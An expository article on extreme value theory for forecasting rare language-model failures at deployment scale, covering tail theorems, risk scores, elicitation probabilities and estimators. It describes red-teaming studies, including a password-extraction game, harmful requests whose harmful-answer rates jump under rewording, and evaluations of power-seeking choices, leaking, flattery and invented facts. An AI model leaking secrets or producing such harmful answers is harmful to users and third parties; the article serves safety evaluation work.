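# Extreme value theory for forecasting rare AI model behaviors at deployment scale

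## The forecasting problem and the theorems behind it

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values of a random quantity, especially values beyond any yet observed. Civil engineers were among its first serious users, in the 1950s, because a structure has to withstand forces that may be greater than any on record. *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (Coles, 2001), a standard textbook, gives the example of a sea wall that must hold back the sea for a hundred years when the local record of sea levels covers only ten.

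The developer of a language model faces a similar problem before release but must extrapolate much further. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day. The extrapolation ratio is the number of deployment queries, n, divided by the number of test queries, m. It is 10 for the sea wall, counting years instead of queries, and a million for a model tested on 1,000 queries and then asked a billion.

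Ordinary pass/fail testing does little to bound the number of failures at deployment scale. If the true failure rate is p, a developer who runs m independent tests will see no failures with probability (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^m = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is therefore one failure in 1,000 queries, a rate that would produce a million failures in a billion queries. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the clean run does not rule out a million failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion queries, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

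A pass/fail record doesn't show how close each pass came to being a failure. Jones and colleagues point out that a model that refuses a query on most attempts can still produce a harmful answer if someone samples enough times. Each query therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. This probability varies continuously from query to query, even when every answer in the test was harmless. It is one example of a risk score, a continuous number for each query that rises as the behavior gets closer or more likely.

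A made-up example shows the value of the extra information. Two models each pass 1,000 tests, where a score above 10 counts as a failure. For model A, 100 scores exceed 2, ten exceed 4 and one exceeds 6, so the count falls tenfold with every two points. If that pattern continues, one query in 100,000 scores above 10, and a billion queries produce about 10,000 failures. For model B, 100 scores exceed 2, ten exceed 3 and one exceeds 4, so the count falls tenfold with every point. If that pattern continues, a billion queries produce about one failure. The 3/m bound is three million failures per billion queries for both models. The two lower estimates depend on whether the patterns continue, and extreme value theory helps by narrowing the forms that a continuation can take.

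### Survival functions and quantiles

Write X for the risk score of a randomly chosen query. The survival function S(x) = P(X > x) is the probability that the score exceeds x. It falls from 1 towards 0 as x rises. A quantile runs the other way, from a probability to a score: the 99th percentile, for instance, is the score that 1% of queries exceed. The most convenient quantile for forecasting is the one-in-n quantile Q(n), the score that a single random query exceeds with probability 1/n:

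S(Q(n)) = 1/n

Q(100) is then the 99th percentile and Q(10,000) is the 99.99th. Jones and colleagues define Q this way for elicitation probabilities. Coles uses the older name "return level", of which the hundred-year flood is a familiar example.

On average, one query in n scores above the one-in-n quantile, Q(n). The chance that at least one of n independent queries does so is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63% when n is large, so the highest score in a deployment of n queries will exceed Q(n) more often than not.

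With m test scores, a developer can estimate S directly from the data down to a probability of about 1/m. Below that, there are no scores to count. A forecast for n queries needs S at probabilities near 1/n, so the developer needs a rule for extrapolating S from probabilities above 1/m to those near 1/n.

### The theorem for block maxima

The older of the two main theorems concerns the largest score in a batch. Let M_n be the maximum of n independent scores, and let F(x) = 1 − S(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x. The maximum stays at or below z only if every score does, so

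P(M_n ≤ z) = F(z)^n

The formula F(z)^n is exact but of little practical help when F is unknown, because raising an estimate to the n-th power greatly magnifies its errors. If F(z) is 0.9999, the largest of 10,000 scores stays below z with probability 37%. Estimating F(z) as 0.999 would give a probability of about 0.005%.

The theorem avoids the need to know F. As n grows, M_n drifts up towards the highest possible score, so its distribution does not settle down by itself. Statisticians therefore subtract a constant b_n and divide by a positive constant a_n, both of which may change with n. If some choice of these constants makes the distribution of (M_n − b_n)/a_n converge to a limit that is not just a single point, the limit must have the form

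G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ) }

wherever the square bracket is positive. Here μ is a location, s > 0 a scale and ξ the shape parameter. At ξ = 0 the formula turns into its limiting case, exp{ −exp[−(z − μ)/s] }, the Gumbel distribution. The whole family is the generalized extreme value distribution. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett stated the result in 1928, in *Limiting Forms of the Frequency Distribution of the Largest or Smallest Member of a Sample*, and Boris Gnedenko gave it a rigorous footing in 1943. It is often compared with the central limit theorem, which does a similar service for averages.

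The exponential distribution shows the convergence in two lines. Its survival function is e^(−x). Taking a_n = 1 and b_n = log n,

P(M_n − log n ≤ z) = (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n → exp(−e^(−z))

which is the Gumbel distribution with μ = 0 and s = 1. The maximum of exponential scores thus climbs like log n, and each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same 2.3 units to it.

Coles sketches why no other limit can occur. The largest of nk scores is also the largest of k batch maxima, each taken over n scores. If the maxima of large batches follow G, up to a shift and a rescaling, then the maximum of k of them follows G^k. But this is also the maximum of a single large batch of nk scores, so G^k must be G with a different location and scale. Only the generalized extreme value family has this property for every k.

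### The theorem for exceedances

The second theorem uses every score above a high threshold u. It describes the excess, the amount by which each of these scores exceeds u.

De Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, asked how much longer a light bulb will last, given that it has already burned for t hours, and how the answer changes as t grows. If lifetimes are exponential, the remaining life has the same distribution at every age. For other lifetimes the distribution changes with t, but after rescaling it may approach a limit. A bulb that survives to age t and then to a later age has simply survived to the later age, so the limiting distribution must keep the same form, apart from its scale, as the starting age increases. De Haan found that, for lifetimes with no upper limit, only the exponential and Pareto (power-law) distributions meet this condition.

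August Balkema and de Haan extended the theory in *Residual Life Time at Great Age* (1974). A year later Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, turned the idea into a method for making inferences about the upper tail of a distribution. In its general form, which also covers scores with a finite maximum, the result is that for a high enough threshold

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ [1 + ξy/σ]^(−1/ξ)

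for y > 0, again wherever the bracket is positive. At ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ). This is the generalized Pareto distribution, or GPD, with scale σ and shape ξ.

The ξ in this formula is the same number as the ξ in the formula for maxima, and a short derivation in Coles explains why. Start from the first theorem in the form F(z)^n ≈ G(z) and take logarithms:

n log F(z) ≈ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)

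For high z the survival probability S(z) is small, so log F(z) = log(1 − S(z)) is very nearly −S(z). Hence

S(z) ≈ (1/n) · [1 + ξ(z − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)

The probability of exceeding u + y, given that the score exceeds u, is S(u + y)/S(u). The factor 1/n cancels in this ratio, leaving [1 + ξy/σ]^(−1/ξ) with σ = s + ξ(u − μ). The exponent is the same at every threshold, but the scale σ changes linearly with u, by ξ for each unit increase. Smith and Weissman report in *Extreme Values* that Pickands proved that the GPD limit for exceedances exists if and only if the limit for maxima exists.

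Turning the second theorem into a forecast takes one more step. If a fraction ζ of all scores exceeds u, then S(x) ≈ ζ[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) for x above u. Setting this equal to 1/n and solving for x gives

Q(n) = u + (σ/ξ) · [(nζ)^ξ − 1]

or, when ξ = 0, Q(n) = u + σ log(nζ). The developer estimates ζ, σ and ξ from the evaluation set and then inserts the deployment size for n. Jones and colleagues work with the case ξ = 0, in which log survival is a straight line in the score.

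### Three kinds of tail

The sign of ξ decides what happens beyond the data.

When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. S(x) eventually falls like the power x^(−1/ξ), so doubling the score divides the probability of exceeding it by a fixed factor, which is four when ξ = 0.5. Heavy-tailed distributions include the Pareto distribution, which economists use for large incomes, and Student's t distribution, for which ξ is one over the degrees of freedom. As an example of such data, Smith and Weissman describe 393 insurance claims by an oil company over 15 years. The largest claim made up 26% of the total amount, and the ten largest made up 55%.

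When the shape parameter ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, so each fixed increase in the score, rather than each doubling, divides the probability of exceeding it by a fixed factor. Waiting times between random arrivals follow the exponential distribution exactly. The normal and gamma distributions also have ξ = 0, though normal-like tails approach the limiting form very slowly.

When ξ is negative, the tail is bounded and the highest possible score is u − σ/ξ. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1, for example, has ξ = −1. The limit for maxima in this class is called the Weibull distribution, which causes some confusion because it is a mirror image of the Weibull distribution that engineers use for lifetimes. The lifetime distribution has no upper limit, and its ξ is zero.

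We can see how much the sign of the shape parameter matters by varying only that parameter for Model A from the example above, with the threshold fixed at 2, 10% of scores above it, and σ fixed at 0.87.

| Shape ξ | Scores above 4 expected in 1,000 tests | Score that one query in 100,000 exceeds | Failures (scores above 10) expected in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5 | 5.7 | none, since no score can pass 6.3 |
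| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 25 | about 540,000 |

The second column shows roughly the information a developer would have. The counts of 5, 10 and 15 differ, but the count of 10 has a standard deviation of about 3, so a single evaluation set could easily give a count closer to that of a neighboring row. Seeing no failures in 1,000 tests would not determine ξ either, since the chance of that is 58% even when ξ = 0.2. Most of the difficulty in forecasting from the tail is in estimating ξ from a small number of high scores.

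### Block maxima and peaks over a threshold compared

Each theorem has its own estimation method. In the block-maxima method, the analyst divides the data into equal blocks, keeps the largest value in each, and fits the generalized extreme value distribution to these maxima. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst picks a threshold and fits the GPD to all the values above it.

If 10,000 test scores are divided into 100 blocks of 100, the block method fits only the 100 block maxima, while the threshold method with a threshold at the 95th percentile fits the top 500 scores. Nearly all of the maxima are among those 500, so the block method discards about 400 high scores that the threshold method keeps. The block method also drops some of the most extreme scores. If the scores fall into blocks at random, only about 64 of the 100 highest will be the maximum of their block. The other 36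 share a block with a higher score, and lower maxima from blocks with none of the top 100 scores take their places.

Using more points can bias the fit, however. A block of 100 corresponds to a threshold at the 99th percentile, which only 100 of the 10,000 scores exceed. Using the top 500 means relying on the GPD formula at scores where it may not yet hold. A higher threshold reduces this bias but increases the variance, because fewer points enter the fit.

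Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, reviewed the theory and found that neither method is better in general, although specialists had long considered it settled that thresholds make better use of the data. For the standard estimators over a common range of shapes, and with as many blocks as exceedances, the block method has the smaller variance and the threshold method the smaller bias. Which method's estimate of ξ converges faster depends on the distribution. The threshold method is faster for Pareto data, which fit the GPD exactly at any threshold, while the block method is faster for data from the Fréchet distribution, the heavy-tailed member of the generalized extreme value family, because they already have the form it assumes. Where the two methods converge at the same rate, maximum likelihood applied to exceedances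 had the smallest overall error of the four combinations compared.

The practical case for thresholds is stronger for language models than this close comparison suggests. Blocks are natural in hydrology, where a year is an obvious unit and old records often contain only the annual maximum. An evaluation set has no such unit, and the developer has every score. The order of the queries is usually arbitrary, so shuffling them would change the block maxima and the forecast, but it would not change which scores exceed a threshold. Bücher and Zhou also recommend the threshold method for estimating a high quantile of the underlying distribution when extremes come in clusters, because the block method then needs an additional correction.

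### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume independent draws from one distribution. The test queries must therefore be independent of one another and come from the same population as the deployment queries. Jones and colleagues explicitly set the evaluation and deployment distributions equal to isolate the risk that comes from scale alone. If users ask different things from what the testers asked, or if a new attack on the model spreads after release, the fitted tail does not describe the deployment queries. Coles similarly warns that a "1,000-year" sea level has a meaning only if conditions stay the same, and that it is more realistic to speak of a level that the sea has a low probability of exceeding in a given year under current conditions.

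The other assumption is that the limit exists, which is easy to overlook because it is in the theorem's "if" clause. According to Pickands, this condition holds for all common continuous distributions, but it can fail for scores that take only whole-number values. The usual counterexample is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) contains a proof that no shifting and rescaling gives the maximum of a Poisson sample a proper limit.

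The maximum of a sample from a discrete distribution has a smooth limit only if the steps in the survival function become small relative to its height further into the tail, but Poisson steps become relatively larger instead. With a mean of 1, the probability of reaching 9 is about a ninth of the probability of reaching 8, and the ratio keeps shrinking at higher counts. As a result, the maximum of a large sample almost always falls on one of two neighboring numbers, whose probabilities keep changing as the sample grows. The largest of 300,000 draws equals 8 with probability 67%. For a million draws, the most likely value is 9, at 57%, with 8 at 32%. For three million draws, 9 is at 68%, and the cycle repeats one number higher. *Oscillations for order statistics of some discrete processes* (2020) describes the resulting histogram as two adjacent columns whose heights oscillate between 0 and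 1.

This matters for the design of a risk score because some scores move in steps, such as a count of the rule violations in an answer or a grade from 1 to 10. An elicitation probability estimated by sampling each query 100 times and counting the bad answers also moves in steps, of 0.01. The binomial distribution, which governs such counts, has no proper limit for its maximum either. Some continuous distributions also lack a proper limit, though they tend to be artificial. One example has the survival function exp(−x − sin x), whose logarithm keeps oscillating around a straight line as x grows.

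Where the limit exists, the theorems guarantee that the GPD becomes accurate as the threshold rises, but they give no rate of convergence. They therefore don't establish how high the threshold must be or how large the error is below that point. For exponential and uniform scores, the GPD is exact at every threshold. For other distributions, convergence can be slow. Bücher and Zhou calculate that for Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the error in the estimate of ξ shrinks at best like m^(−1/4), where m is the number of test queries. Reducing that error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many queries, compared with 100 times as many for an ordinary average. The theory requires the number of exceedances to grow while their share of the sample shrinks to zero, but Bücher and Zhou call this condition "useless in guiding the practical choice" of a threshold for a sample of fixed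 size.

Coles acknowledges that extrapolating to levels nobody has observed takes a leap of faith, which the mathematics does not remove. But some applications require extrapolation anyway, and Coles argues that a formula supported by a limit theorem is better than one without that support. The formula can at least be checked against the extremes already in the data. A model that fits those badly is unlikely to extrapolate well, though a good fit is necessary rather than sufficient for trusting the forecast.

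## Choosing and measuring a risk score

A forecast needs a score that varies among the queries that passed, which a pass/fail result doesn't provide. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the survival function equals the failure rate between 0 and 1, and is zero from 1 onwards. Every failure has the same score, so the excesses over any threshold have no spread to fit.

For some behaviors, the risk score can be computed directly from the model's answer. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study answers that run far too long or repeat themselves, both of which waste computing power. They score length by the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the answer. For repetition, they compute the share of distinct sequences among all two-token sequences in the answer, do the same for three and four tokens, multiply the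 three shares and subtract the product from 1. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give a score of 0.79. In both cases, a failure is defined as a score at or above some cutoff, so failures and passes lie on the same scale.

Harmful advice and leaked secrets have no built-in scale, so the developer has to choose a proxy and forecast that instead.

### What a proxy must satisfy

The behavior must lie at the far end of the proxy's scale. A rudeness score may have a smooth tail, but extending it leads to the rudest answers and not to leaked passwords, since a model can leak a password politely. The order of the scores near the top must also follow the real risk. Mistakes lower down do little damage, because only the highest scores enter the fit. But if harmless queries happen to score highest, the forecast describes queries like them. (Near-miss measures for road traffic raise the same problem.)

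*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) compares a proxy score with full replies. In its password game, the model's standing instructions contain a secret password, and each user prompt tries to extract it. The score is based on the probability that the first token of the reply is the password. The password appeared in 388 of 8,064 longer replies sampled from a four-billion-parameter model. In 170 of those 388 (44%), it appeared only after the first token, which the score does not cover.

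A forecast can still be useful if the score misses 44% of the leaks. If the share of late leaks were the same for every prompt, the prompts would keep their order, and the estimated probabilities would be too low by a factor of about 1.8. But if some prompts lead the model to write a polite opening before the password, those prompts get low scores despite their high risk, and the wrong prompts make up the tail. The total count of late leaks cannot distinguish these cases, so the developer needs full answers to individual prompts, including some that did not score near the top.

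A well-behaved tail is no evidence that a proxy is valid. Schwarzer and Niekum also scored prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, by the length of the answer, by a toxicity classifier, by the probability that the answer begins with a blocklisted word, and by the average improbability of the answer's text under a small language model. Average improbability came closest to the forecast error that their theory predicts, but it has the least to do with harm, since an answer can be improbable because its style is unusual. The toxicity scores had a less well-behaved tail because they bunch up near their maximum.

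### Measuring the elicitation probability

Jones and colleagues base their scores on the elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer to a query shows the behavior. A query at the top of the scale, where p = 1, produces the behavior every time. However, p is difficult to measure, and the methods that use less compute measure something slightly different.

The risk score that takes the least compute is the probability of one fixed output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a given sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which can be computed in a single pass without generating any text. Jones and colleagues wrote one fixed answer for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The probability of that answer is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, because it leaves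 out every other wording. The gap between the bound and the true probability can vary from query to query, so the score can rank queries in the wrong order.

Another option is the probability of a key word, such as a crucial ingredient, given the query and the target sentence up to that word. This takes the same amount of compute and gives higher numbers. But it leaves out the probability that the model begins the sentence at all, so a model that nearly always refuses could still score 0.9. As Jones and colleagues note, this score suits cases where attackers can prefill the answer by writing its opening words themselves.

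In the tests of power-seeking and similar traits, the model chose between two options, one of them misaligned. Because only two answers are possible, the fixed-output method doesn't miss reworded versions of the misaligned one. However, a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

Repeated sampling, which generates k answers to a query and calculates the share that show the behavior, comes closest to the definition. Jones and colleagues used 100 samples per query, or 500 where harmful answers were scarce. Even 100 samples per query require a million answers for 10,000 queries. Jones and colleagues also needed a rule for deciding which answers were harmful. They counted any answer that contained the key word, so a warning against using the ingredient would count as harmful.

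Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce the computation needed, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. The method draws answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of p for the original model.

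Finally, a second model can act as a judge and grade each answer. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a judge with only five grades, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If such grades are used directly as a risk score, many answers tie at the top and the scores have no tail. Angell and colleagues instead counted a grade of 0.75 or more as harmful and estimated how often each query led to a harmful answer.

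| Score | Cost per query | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one fixed output | One pass through the model | Misses all other wordings |
| Probability of a key word | One pass through the model | Assumes the answer has already begun |
| Share of k samples | Hundreds or thousands of answers | Cannot resolve probabilities below about 1/k |
| Importance-sampling estimate | Hundreds of answers | Needs access to the model's weights |
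| Judge's grade of one answer | One answer and one grading | Few distinct grades, and errors by the judge |

### What repeated sampling finds

Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). For each request, they first generated one answer with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers, drawing each token according to the model's own probabilities.

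| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding turns every elicitation probability into 0 or 1, which brings back the pass/fail problem. The repeated samples separate models that the greedy test ranks as equal, and they also change rankings. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, but to more beyond 1,000 samples.

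Judge errors could inflate the last column. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 10,000 harmless answers to a request would contain at least one false alarm 63% of the time. But even if all of Olmo's answers flagged as harmful were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the error rate would be only about two in 100,000. False alarms alone could explain the Llama-3.1-8B figure only if the judge erred about seven times as often on that model's answers. So the differences between models are probably real, but an estimated probability of one in 100,000 for a single request could be mostly judge error. Importance sampling does not remove the problem, since it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, rightly or wrongly.

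With 500 to 1,000 samples per query, the importance-sampling estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, a 10- to 20-fold reduction. If the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples would contain none 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues found similar reductions for two other behaviors, flattering the user's opinions and inventing facts, especially when the behavior was rare.

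The comparison can only verify estimates large enough to measure by ordinary sampling. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018, and the interval is wider relative to the estimate for rarer behavior. Angell and colleagues left out queries for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, but some of their estimates are far lower than 0.001, including one of 5 × 10^(−12) for Phi-4. An importance-sampling estimate can be much too low if the altered copy rarely produces the kind of harmful answer the original model would give, and ordinary sampling could not detect that error in estimates this small.

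### The elicitation score and the shape of the tail

A straight line fitted to elicitation probabilities would eventually pass 1. Jones and colleagues therefore work with the elicitation score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which has no upper limit. A probability of one in a million has ψ = −2.6, while 0.01 has −1.5, 0.5 has 0.4 and 0.99 has 4.6. Near the top, each additional nine (0.99, 0.999, 0.9999) adds about 2.3. Any forecast of ψ converts back to a valid probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). Jones and colleagues motivate the double logarithm by an analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the loss follows a straight line in the logarithm of the computation used.

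The transform changes the shape parameter. Suppose that the tail is exponential in ψ, so that ξ = 0 and

S(ψ) = C·exp(−cψ)

for positive constants C and c. Take a small positive number t. The condition −log p < t is the same as log(−log p) < log t, which is the same as ψ > −log t. Therefore

P(−log p < t) = S(−log t) = C·exp(c·log t) = C·t^c

If the tail is exponential in ψ, the probability that p lies within a small distance t of its maximum of 1 is about C·t^c, because −log p is nearly equal to 1 − p when p is close to 1. *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan, 2010) describes a class of distributions that have a finite maximum and a shape parameter of −1/α, where the survival function falls to zero like the distance from the maximum raised to the power α. Here α = c, so the tail is bounded in p, with shape parameter ξ = −1/c.

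If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it is within t of 1 is t, so c = 1 and ξ = −1, which matches the value given earlier for uniform scores. In this case ψ follows the Gumbel distribution exactly. A third scale, 1/(1 − p), is the average number of samples needed to get one answer without the behavior. On that scale the survival function falls like x^(−c), so ξ = +1/c. With c = 2, the same queries have ξ = 0 on the ψ scale, −0.5 on the p scale and +0.5 on the 1/(1 − p) scale.

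None of these transforms changes the order of the queries, so the forecasts would agree if we knew the tail perfectly, but fits to limited data often disagree. Wadsworth and colleagues analyzed North Sea wave heights and their squares, because the drag force on an offshore platform grows with the square of wave height. The estimated ξ was −0.12 for height, which implies a highest possible wave, and +0.11 for height squared, which implies no limit. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The estimated 100-year wave height was 14.7 meters from the heights and 16.3 meters from the squares, converted back to height.

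The two conclusions cannot both be right, since the square of a bounded height is bounded. Wadsworth and colleagues prove that a power transform leaves the limiting ξ unchanged when ξ is zero or negative, but shifts the shape seen at any finite level. The double logarithm can change even the limit, because it moves the maximum at p = 1 to infinity. The gap between their two forecasts grows with the length of the extrapolation. Wadsworth and colleagues suggest estimating the power along with the other parameters, so that uncertainty about the scale widens the forecast interval.

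For language models, using ψ involves an assumption about the worst case. An exponential tail in ψ has no upper limit, which implies that a large enough deployment will include a query with an elicitation probability arbitrarily close to 1. If a safeguard kept every query below 1%, ψ could not exceed −1.5, and extrapolating along a straight line would eventually overestimate the risk.

A small error in ψ can also mean a large error in probability. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that an error in ψ produces an error in log p roughly proportional to the size of log p. If the forecast of ψ is too high by 0.1, a true probability of 10^(−3) is overestimated by a factor of about 2, and one of 10^(−30) by a factor of about 700. Schwarzer and Niekum fit the line in ψ but measure its errors in log-probability, because the probabilities span many orders of magnitude.

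### Noise in the highest scores

Estimates from repeated sampling vary by chance, so picking the highest ones tends to select overestimates. Suppose 10,000 queries all have a true p of 0.01 and the developer samples each one 100 times. A query produces one harmful answer on average, but it has a 0.05% chance of producing six or more, so about five of the 10,000 will. The highest estimate has a 49% chance of being 0.06 and a 43% chance of being 0.07.

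The developer would see a tail reaching six or seven times the true maximum, even though every query is equally risky. With a million such queries, the highest estimate would most likely be 0.08 or 0.09. A tail fit might predict that increase correctly and still be wrong about the risk, because it describes the estimates rather than the underlying probabilities.

The relative standard error of an estimate of a probability p from k samples is √((1 − p)/(kp)). With 100 samples, it is about 100% for p = 0.01 and 15% for p = 0.3. The distortion is therefore serious when even the riskiest queries produce only a few harmful answers each, and minor when they produce dozens.

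The developer can correct most of the bias by taking the highest-scoring queries after the first round, discarding their old samples and drawing new ones. In the example, 10,000 new samples for each of the top ten would bring the estimates back to about 0.01, with a standard error of 0.001. This takes 100,000 answers, compared with a million for the first round. Jones and colleagues propose a related way to save samples, by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the highest. However, some of the upward bias remains if the final estimates include the samples used to decide which queries to keep.

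The opposite problem occurs when p is well below 1/k, because most queries then produce no harmful answer. With 100 samples, a query with p = 0.0001 has an estimate of zero 99% of the time, so it usually looks the same as one with p = 10^(−9). An estimate of zero has an elicitation score of minus infinity, which no regression can use.

The estimates for the few queries that do produce a harmful answer are also misleading. Among 1,000 queries with p = 0.0001, about ten will have one harmful answer in 100 samples. Those ten all get an estimate of 0.01, which is a hundred times too high, and because they are tied, a line through the ten highest scores has no defined slope. Jones and colleagues raised the number of samples to 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had a nonzero estimate. Even then, they could not fit their comparison method because it assumes ψ is normally distributed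 and needs the scores of all the queries, including those with an estimate of zero. Importance sampling leaves fewer zeros. Angell and colleagues found more queries with a nonzero probability using 500 weighted samples than using 1,000 ordinary ones.

Scores from a single pass, such as the first-token probability in the password game, have no sampling noise of this kind. But they are often only rough proxies for the behavior, and measuring the behavior itself is noisy.

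### Rewording and a test on unseen queries

Angell and colleagues also measured how much p depends on phrasing. They asked Grok-3 for 25 ordinary rewrites of each harmful request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Grok-3 refused for four requests, leaving 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites. The rewrites often shifted the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the most harmful rewrite.

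Choosing the highest of 25 estimates can introduce the selection bias described above, but new samples confirmed the effect. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary samples for the original wording and another 100 for the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. An evaluation set with one wording per request is therefore a poor basis for estimating risk in a deployment where users phrase the same request in many ways. The wordings have to come from the same population as the requests.

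Angell and colleagues also used the 7,725 rewrites to test forecasts. They randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and the other 70% to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the forecast chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. These forecasts were close to the deployment results at several values of τ.

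The test is undemanding, partly because the extrapolation ratio is only about 2.3, with about 2,300 evaluation queries and 5,400 deployment queries. The forecast uses the observed shares without a fitted tail, so it assigns zero probability to any score above the highest one in the evaluation set. The random split also puts rewrites of the same request in both sets. The chance that all 25 rewrites of a request land in the deployment set is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500, so the evaluation set almost certainly contained some version of every request. Splitting by request, with all rewrites of about 93 requests in the evaluation set and all rewrites of the other 216 in the deployment set, would show whether the forecast also holds for requests the developer has never tested.

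## Choosing the threshold and estimating the tail's shape

To forecast beyond the highest score tested, the developer chooses a threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the k scores above it. In choosing u, the developer has to balance the bias from including ordinary scores against the variance from keeping too few extreme ones.

### Maximum likelihood

The usual way to fit the GPD is maximum likelihood, which picks the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. For excesses y₁, …, y_k, the log-likelihood is

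ℓ(σ, ξ) = −k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξy_i/σ)

and a computer searches for the values that maximize it. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, reduce the conditions for a maximum to two averages over the excesses:

average of log(1 + ξy_i/σ) = ξ

average of 1/(1 + ξy_i/σ) = 1/(1 + ξ)

The sign of the estimated ξ depends mainly on how spread out the excesses are. The conditions hold at ξ = 0 only if the average squared excess is twice the square of the average excess, as it is for an exponential distribution. A wider spread pushes ξ above zero, and a narrower one pushes it below.

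Drees and colleagues also prove that the estimate of ξ is approximately normal in large samples if the true ξ is above −1/2. If the threshold is high enough for the bias to be negligible, the standard error is

(1 + ξ)/√k

Suppose a developer tests 2,000 queries and keeps the top 5%. That leaves 100 exceedances, so at ξ = 0 the standard error is 0.1 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. Across that range, the earlier forecast for Model A went from no failures to about 540,000. Because of the square root, a standard error of 0.01 would take 10,000 exceedances, or 200,000 queries at the same 5%. With only ten exceedances it would be about 0.3. (Jones and colleagues, who use the ten highest scores, set ξ to zero instead of estimating it.)

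The formula covers only the variance. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) examines the bias by fitting the GPD to a million simulated exceedances at a time, which makes the random error tiny. One of their examples is the absolute value of Student's t with six degrees of freedom, for which the true ξ is 0.17. The table combines their average estimates with the standard error for an evaluation set of 2,000.

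| Share of scores kept | Exceedances | Average estimate of ξ | Bias | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 200 | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The top 10% is slightly better than the other thresholds here, but a developer with real scores could not calculate the bias column. For exponential scores, which have no bias, the lowest threshold would be best.

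Maximum likelihood breaks down for tails with a hard upper limit and many scores close to it. When ξ is allowed to fall below −1, the likelihood grows without bound as the fitted maximum approaches the highest observed score, so there is no best fit. Between −1 and −1/2 a solution may exist, but the standard error formula no longer applies. If the elicitation score has an exponential tail with rate c, the elicitation probabilities have ξ = −1/c, so the formula holds for them only if c is greater than 2. The elicitation scores themselves have ξ = 0, which avoids the problem. In small samples the estimates can also be badly biased even when the GPD is exactly right, according to Belzile and Davison.

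### The Hill estimator

Bruce Hill proposed a simpler estimator in 1975 for heavy tails. Sort the scores from highest to lowest as X₁, X₂ and so on, and use the (k + 1)th as the threshold:

ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ log(X_i / X_{k+1}), summing over i = 1, …, k

If the probability that a score exceeds x falls as x^(−1/ξ), then for scores above the threshold, log(score/threshold) follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ. The Hill estimator is the average of those logarithms. Its standard error is ξ/√k for k exceedances, so with k = 100 and ξ = 0.5 it is 0.05, compared with 0.15 for maximum likelihood.

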